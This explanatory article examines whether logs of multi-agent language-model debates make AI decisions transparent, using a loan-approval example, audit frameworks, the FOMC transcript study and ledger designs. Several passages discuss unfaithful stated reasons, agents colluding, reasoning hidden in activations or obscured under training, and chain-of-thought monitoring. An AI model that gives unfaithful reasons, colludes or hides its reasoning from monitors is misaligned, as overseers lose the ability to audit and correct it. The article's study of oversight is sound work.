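# Recording the deliberation of many AI agents as a way to make their decisions transparent

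## What a record of AI agents' deliberation contains

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, with instructions, some memory and often tools such as a database or a web browser, so that it can take several steps towards a goal instead of answering once. When several agents work on the same question and exchange messages before settling on an answer, they form a multi-agent system, and their exchange is a form of deliberation. Almost all of it is in ordinary written language, so whoever runs the system can store it for other people to read later, roughly as a committee keeps minutes. Recording this deliberation has been proposed as a way to make AI decisions transparent because people can't read a model's internal computations the way they read an argument.

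How transparent a record makes AI agents' decisions depends first on what it contains. A "log" can be any stored record of a system's events, from a single saved answer to the input and output of every model call.

### How a discussion runs

Researchers mostly study these exchanges under the name multi-agent debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of it and found no agreed definition, so they wrote their own. It requires that two or more AI agents discuss the same task over several rounds and be able to put forward opposing arguments. This excludes an agent that criticises its own draft, and a series of agents that each do a different subtask and pass on the result.

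*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple protocol. Three agents, all copies of one model, first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own previous response and those of the other two, then answers again. The main experiments run for three such rounds.

In that design, all agents write at the same time, as they do in 47 per cent of the approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed. In another 42 per cent, agents take turns, so each message builds on those before it. A known weakness of turn-taking is that early messages can anchor later ones, and few studies control for the order of speakers.

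The agents then need a rule for ending the discussion. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for running such debates, implements three families of rules. Under a consensus rule, the agents continue until more than half of them, more than 66 per cent or all of them agree on one solution. Under a voting rule, they talk for a fixed number of rounds and then vote by naming one favourite, approving several, ranking the options or dividing up to 25 points among them. Under a judge rule, a single agent reviews all the solutions and either picks one or writes a new one. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, majority voting is the most common mechanism, used in 46 per cent of the approaches that formalise one, compared with 21 per cent for consensus. Judges make the final decision in 39 per cent of all approaches. They usually read the entire debate first, so they are the first readers of the record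 as well as part of the system that produced it.

### Who reads whom

Not every agent need receive every message. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, describe a discussion as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second receives the first one's response in each round. They compare three patterns:

- In a fully connected discussion every agent reads every other. Fifteen agents need 210 arrows.
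- In a chain, messages pass down a line. Definitions differ on how much each agent reads. Motger and colleagues draw an arrow only from each agent to the next, whereas in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) each agent sees the answers of all its predecessors, so the first of fifteen sees nothing and the last sees fourteen answers.
- In a tree, answers move upwards and the number of agents shrinks. The same paper arranges its fifteen agents as eight, four, two and one, with each agent above the bottom level combining answers from below.

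Full connection, used by 72 per cent of surveyed approaches, is the most common pattern and the easiest to audit. If every agent reads every message word for word, a person with the messages in order can work out what each agent had seen at each point. With a chain or a tree, they can do this only if the log also records the pattern of connections. About 11 per cent of approaches create a similar problem by condensing messages before delivering them, so the text an agent wrote differs from the text its neighbours received. One system in the survey, CIPHER, has agents exchange vectors of numbers and converts them into text only at the end, so even a complete record of the exchange could be unintelligible to a human reader.

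### One loan application and three layers of record

Suppose a bank has three agents assess an application for a $20,000 loan. This setting is fairly realistic, since *MASCA* (2025) proposes a multi-agent system of language models for credit assessment. All three receive the applicant's file. They answer independently in the first round, read one another's messages before the second and third, and decide by majority vote.

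| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Approve: income covers the repayments | Approve: existing debts are low | Reject: two missed payments last spring |
| Round 2 | Approve: both missed payments date from the weeks when the applicant was changing banks | Approve: no new concerns | Reject: the missed payments still count against the applicant |
| Round 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve: the change of bank explains the missed payments |

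The thinnest record of this discussion is the final answer, "approve", perhaps with a paragraph of justification. A reader of that paragraph cannot tell that one agent recommended rejection twice. Records can shrink to this size by accident. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that when people paste a system's output into an email or a report, the information about its origin is left behind. Their remedy is to build a faint statistical signal into each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor who holds the agents' keys can later estimate which agent produced which passage. However, someone has to install the signal in advance, and it can only label text that survives, so it cannot recover Agent C's objection, which is missing from the final text.

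The transcript comes next and contains the messages the agents sent one another, in order. For the loan, there are nine messages. They reveal the two-to-one split and agent A's remark about the change of bank, and they show that agent C changed its answer afterwards. A transcript contains only public statements, those an agent addressed to the group.

Besides those messages, the full trace includes each agent's prompts, its visible reasoning text (what the model writes before its answer), its tool calls and their results, and changes in the state of the system. Here it would include any query to a credit bureau, the data that came back, and agent C's instructions. If those instructions urged the agents to agree by the last round, the unanimous vote would be weaker evidence that they agreed on the merits.

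In an experiment in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), a model produces four outputs at every turn: a reply, a label for how far it agrees with the previous argument, a choice among fixed options and a statement of its position. Only the reply goes to the other members of the debate, so a transcript of the debate leaves out the other three outputs.

Each agent's inputs matter as much as its outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests failure attribution, the task of identifying from a log which agent and which step caused a failure. Its traces include each agent's role prompt, the exact history visible to it, its configuration and the tool results that the system inserted into its next prompt. When only the outputs were left, accuracy fell from 62 to 51 per cent in identifying the agent and from 28 to 16 per cent in identifying the step. Explaining a change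 of opinion is a different task from finding an error, but the same problem applies, because a sequence of outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent had received.

In practice, logs often fall between these layers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies and found that logging methods generally capture inputs, results, timing and cost well. They less consistently capture the links between agents, reasoning text and the permissions under which an agent acted. A mortgage example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem of missing links. Four agents handle credit, income, property valuation and underwriting, and each writes a thorough log to its own database. The first agent estimates that debts take up 32 per cent of the applicant's income, while the second estimates 35.3 per cent.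 No entry connects the two figures, so an investigator has to match application numbers by hand to notice the difference.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. They help clarify what a log must contain before someone can use it to hold a system accountable. Accountability is the goal, which a system reaches when an auditor can tell whether it followed the rules and, if it broke them, who or what was to blame. Auditing is reconstructing events from evidence. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make auditing possible.

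They derive one condition from each term of the verdict an auditor has to reach, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c its context, ν the finding of compliance or violation, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the evidence.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What it requires in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log holds the query to the credit bureau, its arguments and the data returned |
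| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes failed attempts, retries and approvals as well as the final successful path |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the system complied? | If the bank requires human sign-off, the log has a field for it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | An auditor can follow the chain from the loan officer's request through the agents to each tool |
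| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the evidence? | Nobody can alter agent C's first message without leaving a detectable sign |

Recording more events does little to improve any of these. A log that notes every database query but omits the contents of each query scores well on coverage and badly on what Nian, Yuan and colleagues call fidelity. Policy checkability is stricter still. When an auditor checks a log against a rule such as "a human must approve loans above $15,000", there are three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If no relevant entry contains a required field, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds.

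Integrity comes in four grades. In the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second, an append-only log, prevents deletion and reordering. The third, a hash-chained log, links each entry to the others through short fingerprints computed from their contents, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it. The highest grade adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that made it. The other four dimensions depend on integrity, since even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

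Nian, Yuan and colleagues concede that their proposed framework has gaps. They have not formally proved that five dimensions are enough, given guidance on how high a system must score on each, or carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "obtain approval before lending", which excludes rules like "treat applicants fairly".

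A more important limit for deliberation is that the framework covers actions a policy might govern, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations, and deliberately excludes the models' internal states. The bank's log could satisfy all five conditions, and an auditor could use it to establish that agent C switched to "approve" in round 3, which messages it had received and which rules applied, yet still be unable to establish why it switched.

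### What happened and why it happened

Transparency can mean auditability or faithfulness. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, lists the two as separate aims. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a complete trace of a software failure can fit several causal explanations.

A stated reason is faithful if it really did play the part in producing the output that it claims to have played. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more exact version for the reasoning text of a single model. An explanation, in their usage, is an account of why and how the model produced an output, and it is faithful if it correctly describes the causally important parts of the underlying computation. It need not list every internal operation. They divide the requirement into four criteria:

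- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If one can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion actually rests on the stated reasoning, and not on some other factor that the reasoning dresses up afterwards.
- Completeness: the account discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

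The last criterion, soundness, fits poorly with the other three and matters less, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, but they include it among criteria they call jointly necessary.

Their example of a failure is a school exercise. A model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which is 30 cm, but someone has added the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without saying where the sum came from. In experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively. Other researchers have cautioned that such tests may overstate the problem,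 but the results are enough to rule out taking a stated reason at face value.

Agent C also gives a reason in its last message: the change of bank explains the missed payments. At least three accounts of why it changed its mind fit the transcript equally well.

Agent C may have changed its answer because agent A's remark raised a consideration that agent C had not weighed. If so, agent C would have switched even if agent A had been the only one in favour of approval, and would not have switched if agent A had left the remark out.

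Alternatively, agent C may have deferred to the majority, since two agents favoured approval in both earlier rounds. If so, two votes without reasons would have had the same effect, and agent C produced the sentence about the bank to justify a decision that was already settled.

Copying is perhaps the hardest explanation to notice. Agent C's input in round 3 contained the word "approve" and a reason for it. On this account, the model repeated both, and neither the argument's merit nor the number of supporters affected its answer. It might just as readily have repeated "reject" if that word had appeared in the same place in the prompt.

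The stated reason is faithful on the first account and unfaithful on the other two, although the words are identical in all three. Batra and colleagues conclude more generally that a transcript alone is not enough to establish what in a message caused another agent to change its answer. Which account is true affects how much the bank can rely on the unanimous vote. If agent C was persuaded, its vote reflects an answer to its objection. If it deferred or copied, the bank still has the original two-to-one split, but the final vote no longer shows it.

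Agent C might also have switched without reading anything from the others, just because the system asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that GPT-4o agents changed 37 per cent of their answers on disputed questions when asked to reconsider with no information from their peers. Or Agent C may have changed only its public statement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) raises this question about agents that join a majority. One way to investigate this is to ask the agent for a private answer to the same question, in a separate call that the other agents never see. However, a private answer is still an output and does not give direct access to a belief.

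A full trace can rule out some explanations. If it shows that the program relaying the messages cut off agent A's round 2 message before the remark about the bank, then that remark did not persuade agent C, even though it appears in the transcript. If the full trace leaves several explanations possible, an investigator has to rerun round 3 with something changed, for instance removing agent A's argument but keeping its vote.

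## The argument that a group can be transparent when its members are not

An auditor who can't tell why one agent changed its vote might still hope to understand how the group reached its decision, since the agents exchanged their arguments in writing. Craig Kaplan bases a design for very advanced AI on a similar hope in *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), a white paper for his company iQ. He argues that individual agents can remain black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody can follow, as long as people can inspect the structure through which the agents work together.

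### Kaplan's design

Kaplan starts by contrasting two kinds of AI. Early programs such as the Logic Theorist, which proved mathematical theorems in 1956, followed explicit rules that a person could read. They did not scale, because researchers tried for decades to write down even what a five-year-old knows and failed. Language models learn from data and scale well, but their knowledge is spread over billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody can work out where all of it is stored or predict exactly how a model will respond.

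Kaplan wants many opaque agents to solve problems together on a network, using a shared "symbolic architecture" that he describes as transparent and "completely auditable". Symbolic here means explicit, like the rules of early AI programs. He argues that individual agents need not be transparent if their joint problem solving follows predictable rules and people can audit it. He compares this to a society, which can be safe and lawful without anyone knowing how each citizen's brain processes information, because the law regulates what people do.

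iQ has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The white paper calls the design the fastest, safest and most profitable path to superintelligence, and refers interested readers to more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and design disclosures. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but the white paper itself offers little evidence for it. It doesn't specify what form the agents' exchanges would take or what an auditor would check, and it reports no trial in which anyone audited such a network. Its one example of a working system is a hedge fund that drew on "collective intelligence" and ranked in the top ten in 2018, which is evidence about investment returns and not about transparency.

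The agents in most debate research also lack a symbolic architecture. They exchange ordinary prose, which people can read but which follows no fixed rules of inference. So a transcript of their discussion has, at best, the auditability Kaplan wants but not the predictability.

### Four premises

To get from "people can inspect the exchange" to "the decision is transparent", the argument needs four premises, which Kaplan does not set out separately:

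1. The thinking that matters passes between the agents.
2. It passes in a form that people can store and read.
3. What the agents write reflects what drives the decision.
4. Someone can read it in time to act on it.

The thinking might instead happen inside a single agent. Suppose agent A's model learned from its training data to associate certain employers with reliable repayment, and A approves the loan mainly because of this association. A sends the other agents a message about the applicant's income but never mentions the association to them.

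*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect at least difficult thinking to show up in text. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can do only a limited amount of computation internally, so for sufficiently complicated problems they have to write out intermediate steps and build on them. The speaker adds that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning text even when told to.

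However, this argument concerns an agent's own reasoning text, which it doesn't have to send to anyone, so it supports keeping a full trace more than it supports relying on the transcript. It also doesn't cover easy problems, and a loan application may be easy enough for a model to decide before it writes anything. The transcript could reveal even less as Kaplan's network grows, because he expects to add much more powerful single models as companies develop them, and an agent that can solve more of a problem alone has less to tell the others.

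Even if the important thinking passes between agents, people may be unable to read it. Two agents might communicate through a shared file that the log omits, or exchange vectors of numbers, as in the CIPHER system. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* discusses a related possibility, "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of in text. If developers adopted neuralese widely, full traces would contain much less of each agent's thinking. Text can also become harder to read, because training that rewards only correct answers may favour wording that carries more information than a human reader would notice.

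As agent C's final message showed, an agent's stated reason may not reflect what drove its vote. Researchers test for this by asking agents for private answers or by changing the messages they receive. But even if agent C's reason accurately explained its vote, that reason may have played no part in the group's decision. The bank's three agents decide by majority, and agents A and B had favoured approval from the start. If they held to that, the loan would have been approved whatever agent C wrote. The voting rule and the order of speakers can drive an outcome without any agent mentioning them.

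The last premise, about reading the record in time, is easy to satisfy for nine short messages and much harder for a network of millions of agents. Kaplan says his design would stay safe even when humans can no longer keep pace with it. In that case, either fixed rules or other AI systems would have to do the checking. Fixed rules can check only what someone has thought to specify. Relying on AI checkers would hand responsibility for AI safety to other AIs, which is Kaplan's criticism, in the same white paper, of Constitutional AI, a method in which one model polices another according to written principles.

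Some uses of a record do not require all four premises. An auditor who wants to establish only what happened needs a readable, genuine log and the time to read it. Explaining why the bank approved the loan also requires the first and third premises to hold.

### Other ways to live with opaque models

Eric Drexler relies even less than Kaplan on understanding the parts. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides a large project into roles like those of a human organisation. Competing models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan with advice from AI systems that compete to find flaws. Specialised agents then carry out small tasks within a set budget and schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, describes these arrangements as structured workflows and holds that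 the structure makes the results trustworthy even without a guarantee that each component is reliable.

Drexler allows that any component might lie, so his argument doesn't depend on the agents' messages being faithful, but it does depend on the agents not colluding. Collusion is easiest, he argues, among a few similar systems that can all communicate freely, interact repeatedly and observe one another's actions. It becomes fragile among many different systems with conflicting objectives and limited communication, especially if a single defector can ruin the scheme.

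By these criteria, the simple debate protocol is a poor safeguard against collusion. It has most of the features that make collusion easy, since it uses three copies of one model, which read all of one another's messages over several rounds. However, the narrow channels that Drexler prefers are harder to audit than full connection. None of this matters much for a loan decision if the agents have no hidden aim to collude over. For more capable systems, Drexler argues from elementary game theory and not from experiments. His approach also leaves people choosing between plans they may be unable to evaluate without the AI advisers.

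Conjecture, an AI company, considers the black boxes themselves a problem. It wants developers to write as much of a system as possible in ordinary code and to restrict language models to small, well-defined jobs within it. One of its inspirations is Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks such as making a chest, rather than controlling the game directly. These programs were kept in a library, where later programs could reuse them and anyone could read what the system had learned to do.

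Although Voyager's individual programs were readable, its library as a whole was not necessarily so. Conjecture points out that the library came to include clumsy, overly specific programs such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". The company hopes to control this sprawl with human review, better debugging tools and measures of code complexity. It would eventually like to trace what a model knows, and how it generalises, back to the data it learned from, but says that training the right kind of model for this from scratch is too expensive for now. A common objection is that developers often gain capability by giving up legibility, so less legible competitors might win. Conjecture replies that building illegible systems is a political choice that governments could prevent. If Conjecture is right about black boxes, Kaplan is looking for transparency at too high a level, because inspecting the exchange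 between agents does not correct the faults inside them.

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight". The idea is to have a language model think out loud and use that text to detect reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as a plan to deceive them. The method leaves the model opaque and tries to make its written reasoning trustworthy. Lanham had a single model in mind, but her conditions for success also apply to a group.

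Researchers would first need tests of whether the reasoning is authentic, meaning roughly that bad reasoning couldn't go on unseen. They would then need models that pass. One suggestion is to build networks with fewer layers, which can do less step-by-step computation internally and so depend more on what they write. Another is to train a second network to guess the final answer from the model's internal state halfway through its reasoning, and to train the model to make that guess fail. If this worked, the model would not have settled on its answer before writing out the steps. Automated tools would scan the text, and block an action when they find something wrong, only after models pass the tests.

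Kaplan's argument assumes that the text reflects the thinking, but Lanham treats this as an open research problem. She described her early tests as far from foolproof, and in July 2023 she posted follow-up work on measuring and improving faithfulness. A sceptic could say that confirming that all of a model's important reasoning appears in its text is as hard as understanding its internals, which the method was meant to avoid. Lanham also suggested training a model on whether people approve of its reasoning, once the two conditions hold, but cautioned that this could push the model to obscure its reasoning.

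Even completely honest reasoning covers only what the agents considered. If none of the bank's agents asks whether the repayments would leave the applicant unable to pay rent, the transcript will contain no sign of that danger, so an auditor would have to think of it independently. Lanham accepted this limit and aimed her proposal at reasoning people would reject if they saw it.

### A human committee on the record

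Kaplan's comparison with society works better as an argument about control than about transparency. People regulate each other's conduct without inspecting brains, but they also care about reasons. Criminal courts distinguish murder from manslaughter largely by what the defendant intended, which they infer from messages, behaviour and testimony. Jurors can do this partly because their minds are much like the defendant's, and they have no such familiarity with language models. Society also benefits from having members who differ from one another and fear punishment, whereas three copies of one model may all miss the same problems, and no obvious punishment would deter them.

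The comparison also assumes that a group will deliberate in much the same way when outsiders can read the record. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested what happened when the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, learned that outsiders could read its record. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

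Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economic theory suggests that publication could have two opposing effects on members who care about their reputations. They might prepare more thoroughly, which Hansen and colleagues call discipline, but they might also avoid standing out, which is conformity. Both effects should be stronger for less experienced members, because outsiders know less about their ability.

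To look for these effects, Hansen and colleagues compared meetings from the four years before the discovery with those from the four years after it. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee at the time and counted their words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate what each member talked about. They separately analysed each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and its more spontaneous discussion of policy, in which Greenspan stated his preference first.

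In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words after the change but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. This looks like a shift from conversation to speeches. However, the economy had also changed over those years, and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested whether newcomers changed more than veterans, using this equation:

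y_it = α_i + δ_t + ηE_it + φ(T_t × E_it) + ε_it

y_it is a measure of how member i spoke at meeting t, such as the number of questions asked. α_i captures the member's usual habits, and δ_t captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. E_it is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and η is the ordinary effect of that experience. T_t is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient φ measures how the effect of experience shifted once members knew about the transcripts. When y_it was the count of numbers spoken in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, an increase of roughly half the earlier average.

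The table gives the extra change for newcomers on the same 20-year comparison. The percentages are relative to the average before the change.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers spoken | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Topics | Less like those of colleagues | Narrower range |
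| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers apparently prepared more for the planned discussion and then took fewer risks in the spontaneous one. The evidence that they prepared more is stronger than the evidence that they withheld disagreement. The dissent figure in the last row is a statistical estimate based on the topics a member discussed. When Hansen and colleagues instead used an earlier study's direct coding of spoken dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant. The estimated effect also lost significance when they raised the number of topics in the model from 40 to 70. The falls in questions and statements don't depend on the topic model, and a test with a made-up change in October 1990 produced almost no significant effects.

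To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether the topics they raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential, including on Greenspan, which suggests that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But a newcomer who had only become better at guessing what Greenspan would discuss next would also score as more influential, which weakens this evidence. Hansen and colleagues don't claim that monetary policy improved as a result.

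### What carries over to AI agents

Concern about careers explains both effects, but it doesn't apply directly to language-model agents, which have no careers and often no memory of a discussion once it ends. Training could still create similar pressure. If a developer scores transcripts on how reasonable they look and trains agents on the scores, the agents will tend to produce reasonable-looking transcripts whether or not their decisions improve. Every copy of the trained model would have this tendency, whereas on the committee the change was concentrated among newcomers.

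In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee's July 2025 meeting with language-model agents playing its members, and found more dissent in a scenario with political pressure. But the researchers had instructed the agents to reflect that pressure, as George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* explains, so the result doesn't show that the agents were sensitive to outside scrutiny. A closer parallel to 1993 would be to give two groups of agents the same data, tell only one group that outsiders will read the transcript, and compare the discussions.

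The simulation is more relevant to whether the important thinking passes between agents. Kazinnik and Sinclair also ran a statistical voting model that started from the same estimates of each member's preferred interest rate. It produced a rate of 4.38 per cent, compared with 4.42 per cent for the language-model agents. The small gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that the starting positions largely determined the result and the agents' exchanges added little. In a later version of the project, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) tested the agents on 218 past meetings, and the simulation correctly classified 91 per cent of decisions as a rise, a cut or no change. That is impressive forecasting, but it doesn't show that the agents reached their decisions through discussion, or that their discussion resembled that of the real members.

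The committee's experience also shows how deliberation can move to places where it isn't recorded. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit other Washington-based members individually to explain which way he was leaning, and the published transcripts don't include those conversations. At the Bank of England, members of the equivalent committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to encourage preparation without stifling debate. The same arrangement would not make an AI system's deliberation transparent, because an auditor would receive each agent's polished case for its final position but not the exchange in which agent C raised the missed payments and agent A answered.

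## How records are designed, and whether they can be trusted

An auditor may receive the agents' whole exchange or only its polished conclusion, depending on what the system's designers store with each message and who controls the log afterwards. The company that runs the agents usually keeps the log too, and may have reasons to change it.

### One log entry, field by field

In round 2 of the loan discussion, agent A pointed out that both missed payments date from the weeks when the applicant was changing banks. Suppose agent A had first used a tool to look up the applicant's account history. A full log entry for its message, with the identifier A2, could contain the following:

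| Field | Content | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent A | Identifies the agent to investigate if the message is wrong |
| Recipients | Agents A, B and C | Confirms that the system addressed the remark to agent C |
| Time | 10:02:07 | Places the message before the vote |
| Parent events | A1, B1, C1 and T1 | Lists the earlier messages and the tool result that agent A received |
| Model version | The exact release of the model, with its settings | Lets someone rerun the step on the same model |
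| Prompt | Agent A's instructions, the applicant's file and the round 1 messages, exactly as sent | Would reveal an instruction to look for reasons to approve |
| Tool result | T1: an account history with a change of bank in April | Distinguishes a fact that agent A looked up from one it made up |
| Output | "Approve: both missed payments date from the weeks when the applicant was changing banks" | Preserves the message itself |

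*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a similar layout, using the example of an assistant that adds an event to someone's calendar. Each entry has its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by everything done for the same request, and the identifier of a parent event. It also names the person on whose behalf the agent acted and the permissions the agent held at the time.

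Auditors rebuild a discussion mainly from the parent field. Timestamps are a poor guide to order, because clocks on different servers can disagree and agents in the same round write simultaneously. With parent links, an auditor can start from agent C's final message, C3, and work backwards. Its parents are A2, B2 and C2. Each of those has A1, B1 and C1 among its parents, and those three lead back only to the applicant's file. So the auditor can tell that there were three rounds and that no agent had read the others' messages before giving its first answer. If C3 listed only B2 and C2 as parents, that would mean agent A's second message had not reached agent C in time for the last round.

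Kuehlewind and Birkholz's example entries have room for only one parent each. That suits an assistant carrying out one action after another, but every later message in a fully connected discussion has at least three parents, so each entry in a log of deliberation needs a list of parents.

Some designs store only the fingerprint, or hash, of a document. Almost any change to the document produces a different fingerprint. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, each log entry holds separate fingerprints of the information the system retrieved, one agent's proposal and another agent's critique of it. This keeps entries small and patients' details out of the log. But an auditor can use a fingerprint only to confirm that a surviving copy matches the original. If nobody kept the critique, the auditor can't recover it from the fingerprint.

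### Records that help to make the decision

Entries like A2 come from a logging program that plays no part in the decision, so if it crashed, the bank's agents would vote exactly as before. Some researchers have instead designed systems that can't reach a decision without producing the record.

Sterling (2026) starts *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* with a simple example of failure. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither can see the other's actions. Each purchase fits the budget on its own, but if both agents buy at once, they spend $105,000. An ordinary shared log would record the overspending accurately but wouldn't prevent it.

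In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A "meta-agent" with a view of the whole system checks each proposal against a list of rules, such as the spending limit, and then approves it, rejects it or escalates it to a person. The meta-agent needs no language model, since it only applies a checklist. Every decision adds exactly one entry to an append-only ledger. An approval comes with the new state of the system, and a rejection comes with the rule the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the meta-agent never approves a change that breaks a rule and that the ledger records every decision, even if the agents' proposals are mistaken or malicious. People can overrule the checklist, but they have to record their decision in the ledger in the same format.

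Sterling developed the design for medical billing in Arizona, where the number of laboratory drug tests the state will pay for depends on how long a patient has gone without a positive result. In one example, a patient has a laboratory test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second laboratory test to confirm the result. The positive screening moves the patient from a limit of three laboratory tests in 90 days, which applies to patients with a long clean record, to a limit of one every seven days. The second test is too soon under the new limit, but a billing agent using the patient's old status would expect the state to pay for it. A meta-agent that sees both the billing and the clinical information can catch the conflict, and the ledger then shows which rule was involved.

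The guarantee depends on how well the rules are written, and Sterling accepts that a bad rule will be enforced and recorded just as reliably as a good one. The bank could use a checklist to block any loan above $15,000 that lacks human approval, but not to decide whether a change of bank excuses two missed payments, which is what the agents were discussing.

In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) try to record more of the argument. Their central rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record". An agent can't save a memory or start a plan until someone has filed a record with a verdict. The record has fields for the claim, its type, the premises and evidence, the unstated assumptions that connect them to the claim, the objections, and whatever is still missing. Software checks the format and rejects incomplete records. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections are added as linked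 revisions. Any program that acts on a record must add what it did.

Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A predictive model assigns high confidence to a planned route, but its own scores indicate that the situation is unlike those it was trained on. The record therefore marks the decision as deferred and calls for a drone observation. A revised record then authorizes a different route. The example is invented, and Chang and Chang report no experiments. They acknowledge as a weakness that a language model may fill in the record. They answer that the fields at least turn its output into separate claims that someone can check. That is a real advantage over loose prose, but a model can complete every field correctly with reasons that played no part in its choice.

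ARGORA, from Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, goes further and computes the decision from the arguments. Several expert agents each put forward a main answer, and they then add arguments that support or attack it, or that support or attack one another. The result is a tree with the main answer at its root. A separate model, the orchestrator, gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1. The system then works from the outermost arguments towards the root with this formula:

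σ(a) = ι_w(a)(α_π(a)(σ(c₁), …, σ(cₙ)))

Here σ(a) is the final strength of argument a, w(a) is its starting score, and c₁ to cₙ are the arguments attached directly to it. π(a) records which of these support a and which attack it. The function α combines the strengths of these arguments into one number, and ι uses that number to raise or lower the starting score. An argument with nothing attached keeps its starting score.

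Jin and colleagues test several versions of these functions. The default version, DF-QuAD, takes its name from earlier work on formal argumentation. It combines the strengths of an argument's supporters, s₁, s₂ and so on, into S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and combines the attackers' strengths into T in the same way. If S is at least as large as T, the argument's strength becomes w + (1 − w)(S − T). Otherwise it becomes w − w(T − S).

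Suppose "approve the loan" starts at 0.50. "Income covers the repayments" supports it with a strength of 0.40, and "the applicant missed two payments" attacks it with a starting score of 0.60. Agent A's remark about the change of bank attacks that objection with a strength of 0.80. The objection falls to 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.12, and approval rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × (0.40 − 0.12) = 0.64. To find out how much the remark mattered, ARGORA deletes the link between it and the objection and repeats the calculation. If "reject the loan" has a strength of 0.50 in its own tree, the remark decides the outcome:

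| | With agent A's remark | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the objection | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Strength of "approve" | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strength of "reject" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

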